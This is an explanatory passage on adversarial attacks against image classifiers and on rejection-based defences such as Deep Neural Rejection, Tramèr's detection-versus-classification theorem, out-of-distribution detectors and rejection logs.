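Suppose the two clouds of the earlier example lie in feature space, and an attacker wants the classifier to label an item from A, around (0, 0), as B, around (4, 0). An attacker who considers only the classifier might move the item to (10, 0), where the classifier gives B a probability near 1 but a novelty rejector withholds the answer. An *informed* attacker, who also considers the rejector, would aim for the area around (4, 0), where the item looks like an ordinary member of B. The rejector stops this attacker only if the attacker can't change the item enough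 to reach the region the rejector accepts as B.

### Deep Neural Rejection

Sotgiu and colleagues built a defence called Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) on this idea. It is a dependent rejector that scores three layers of an already trained network. These are the last three layers for handwritten digits, and the last layer plus two earlier ones for CIFAR-10. The last layer alone is not enough, because even a small change to a picture can make its features there indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker wants.

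Each layer gets a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Unlike a one-class machine, it learns to tell the ten classes apart, but its class scores also fall as an input moves away from the training data. The three machines produce 30 scores per picture. A fourth machine, the combiner, turns these into one final score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$. The system then applies the rule

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if } \max_k g_k(x)\le\theta\\ \arg\max_k g_k(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

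The combiner therefore supplies the answer without using the network's own prediction. Training requires no adversarial examples. Sotgiu and colleagues trained the combiner on scores for pictures that had not been used to train the layer machines, and set $\theta$ to reject 10% of unaltered pictures.

*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) reports that DNR's accuracy without an attack was 96.1% on digits and 91.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures apparently leave out rejections, since a system that rejects 10% of pictures can't exceed 90% if rejections count as errors. DNR is slow because it compares each picture with many stored reference points, 25,555 of them on CIFAR-10. *FADER* proposes a faster version that needs only 900 and has an accuracy of 89.2%.

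Sotgiu and colleagues tested DNR against informed attackers who could make increasingly large changes to pictures. With small changes, the rejection rate rose above 10% because the altered pictures' features were far from the training data. With larger changes, the rate fell again as the pictures became indistinguishable from ordinary members of the wrong class. DNR still did better than the undefended network and slightly better than a version that scores only the last layer.

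Crecchi and colleagues also tested attackers who did not know about the rejector. On digits, DNR's accuracy rose again when the changes were largest, because the altered pictures were so far from the training data that DNR rejected them.

Both papers count rejections in a way that makes the defence look better under weak attacks. They count a rejection as an error if the picture is unaltered and as a success if it is altered. Suppose a system labels 88% of unaltered pictures correctly, mislabels 2% and rejects 10%. Its accuracy is 88%. If an attacker alters every picture too slightly to change any of these decisions, its accuracy rises to 98%.

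In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) first repeated the original kind of test on 100 pictures, and DNR either rejected or correctly labelled 75% of them. In a better-designed test, this fell to 3%. Several of DNR's developers co-wrote the new paper. Their original test had assumed an informed attacker, but that isn't enough if the simulated attack is weak. Sotgiu and colleagues describe one check for this, which is to keep raising the limit on how much the attacker can change the picture. Accuracy should eventually reach zero, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with one from another class. If it doesn't, the test has probably overestimated the defence.

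### Attackers who ignore the detector

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* compared eight detectors on attacks by someone who knew the classifier but knew nothing about the detector. The table shows the average share of successful attacks caught by three of them, all of which learn only from unaltered pictures. The second fits one-class machines to the features and outputs of the network's layers, and the third uses the reconstruction error of autoencoders.

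| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Unaltered pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNR | 67.2% | 27.2% | 34.5% | 10% |
| One-class machines | 99.8% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 10% |
| Autoencoders | 78.7% | 10.1% | 40.4% | under 1% |

The results on digits do not predict those on the other datasets well. Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the averages do not show. DNR caught 4.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs altered by one attack, which is lower than the share of unaltered photographs it rejected. When one attack changed photographs by up to 32 brightness steps, the autoencoders caught all of them. When the changes were limited to 8 steps, which was still enough to ruin the classifier's accuracy, the autoencoders caught only 0.7%, about the same as their false-alarm rate.

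### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size $e$ can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to changes of size $e/2$. Noticing that someone has tampered with a picture is therefore closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than it may seem.

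Here "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an ordinary input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $e$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier receives an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have moved up to $e/2$ from $x$, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
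2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$. If it labels $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $e$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$. The search may find a different input $x'$ first, but $x'$ is also within $e/2$ of $\hat x$, so it is within $e$ of $x$. At that distance the detector gives only the correct label or a rejection, and it didn't reject $x'$, so the label is correct.

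For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A at 0 and class B at 10. A detector answers "A" between -1 and 1 and "B" between 9 and 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust to changes of size 8, since moving 0 by that much never produces the answer "B". If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects the input. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers "A". The factor of two comes from inputs like 5, which is equally far from both classes, so the detector can safely reject it but a classifier would have to guess.

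Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The new classifier is too slow to run, because trying just three settings for each brightness value in a CIFAR-10 photograph gives a number of combinations with 1,466 digits. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this makes strong detection results suspicious, because the evidence so far suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. Nobody has proved that slow computation can't help, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular detector fails.

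### What this implies for published results

The theorem lets readers compare a detector's published results with those of the best robust classifiers. Tramèr adds up the detector's rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so it was robust on at least 56% of pictures. The theorem converts this detector into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large on 56% of pictures. The best classifier known at the time was robust on 10%.

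The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The one-class detector in the table above implied 96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for the best classifier. The Mahalanobis score implied 81%, compared with 59%. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as claims about every attack of the same size. This may be unfair to a paper that claimed only to catch particular attacks, but it is the right standard for anyone relying on the detector for security.

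Many detectors that looked strong have since failed against informed attackers. Better testing guidelines did not immediately solve the problem. Pintor and colleagues cite a re-examination of 13 defences published after such guidelines appeared, which found that all 13 were less robust than reported.

Results with mathematical guarantees show that rejection offers some advantage. One CIFAR-10 classifier is provably robust on 39% of pictures to changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A detector is provably robust on nearly as many, 37%, to changes of up to 8/255. The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the size of change the system can withstand, as the theorem predicts.

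The theorem requires a distance measure in which two steps of $e/2$ never add up to more than $e$. Stickers or patches placed on part of a picture are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed. That measure doesn't have this property, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Recent work on out-of-distribution detectors

The detectors in OOD benchmarks have had less testing of this kind. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls their robustness "insufficiently explored". It also objects to treating every altered picture as OOD. If someone has altered a photograph of a dog and the classifier still labels it "dog", there is no need to reject it. This objection is reasonable if the classifier is robust, but if it isn't, rejecting some pictures needlessly may be better than accepting wrong labels.

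In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet networks, using attacks aimed only at the classifier. Several strong detectors did little better than random guessing on at least one network, and which network they failed on varied by detector. A detector that relies on a single signal fails when an attack happens to leave that signal looking normal.

Their own detector, TriScore, combines three signals:

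- whether the class scores as a whole look unusual
- how close the prediction is to changing
- whether the class probabilities stay the same when the picture is mirrored or slightly cropped.

TriScore's second signal is the top class's lead over its closest rivals, divided by how quickly that lead changes with the network's features. If the lead is 6 and shrinks by 3 for each unit of change in the features, the prediction is about 2 units from changing. The third signal suits photographs of objects better than digits or text, which can change meaning when mirrored. TriScore gives more weight to whichever signals are outside their normal range.

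TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, and the highest AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network. But these attackers did not take TriScore into account, so the results are comparable to the table of uninformed attacks above, not to the later test of DNR.

Another approach is smoothing, which *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) applies to OOD detection. Smoothing usually averages a model's output over many copies of the input, each with different random noise, so that a small deliberate change has less effect. More noise generally protects against larger changes but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

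### What a rejector adds to security

A novelty rejector can still catch inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, such as a mistyped heart rate or a drone among shoes. Tramèr's result doesn't limit this use, because nobody chose these inputs to get past the rejector. The rejector can also stop some attackers who reuse an existing attack without checking for a rejector, though the share it stops varies greatly between detectors and attacks.

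The rejector's log may be more useful than the rejections themselves, because repeated rejections can expose an attacker. Suppose a rejector catches 70% of a careless attacker's attempts and turns away 10% of ordinary inputs, with each input judged independently. After ten attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success, but the log contains about seven rejections from the same account. An honest user with ten inputs has only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of seven or more rejections. An honest seller's photographs resemble one another, however, so they are more likely to be rejected together than this calculation assumes. The marketplace should therefore use real sellers' rejection counts to set its limit on rejections per account.

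A log of rejected inputs helps only if someone reviews it, and an attacker could overload the reviewers by sending many inputs designed to be rejected. An informed attacker may also practise on a copy of the system and send only an input that gets through, which leaves nothing in the log.
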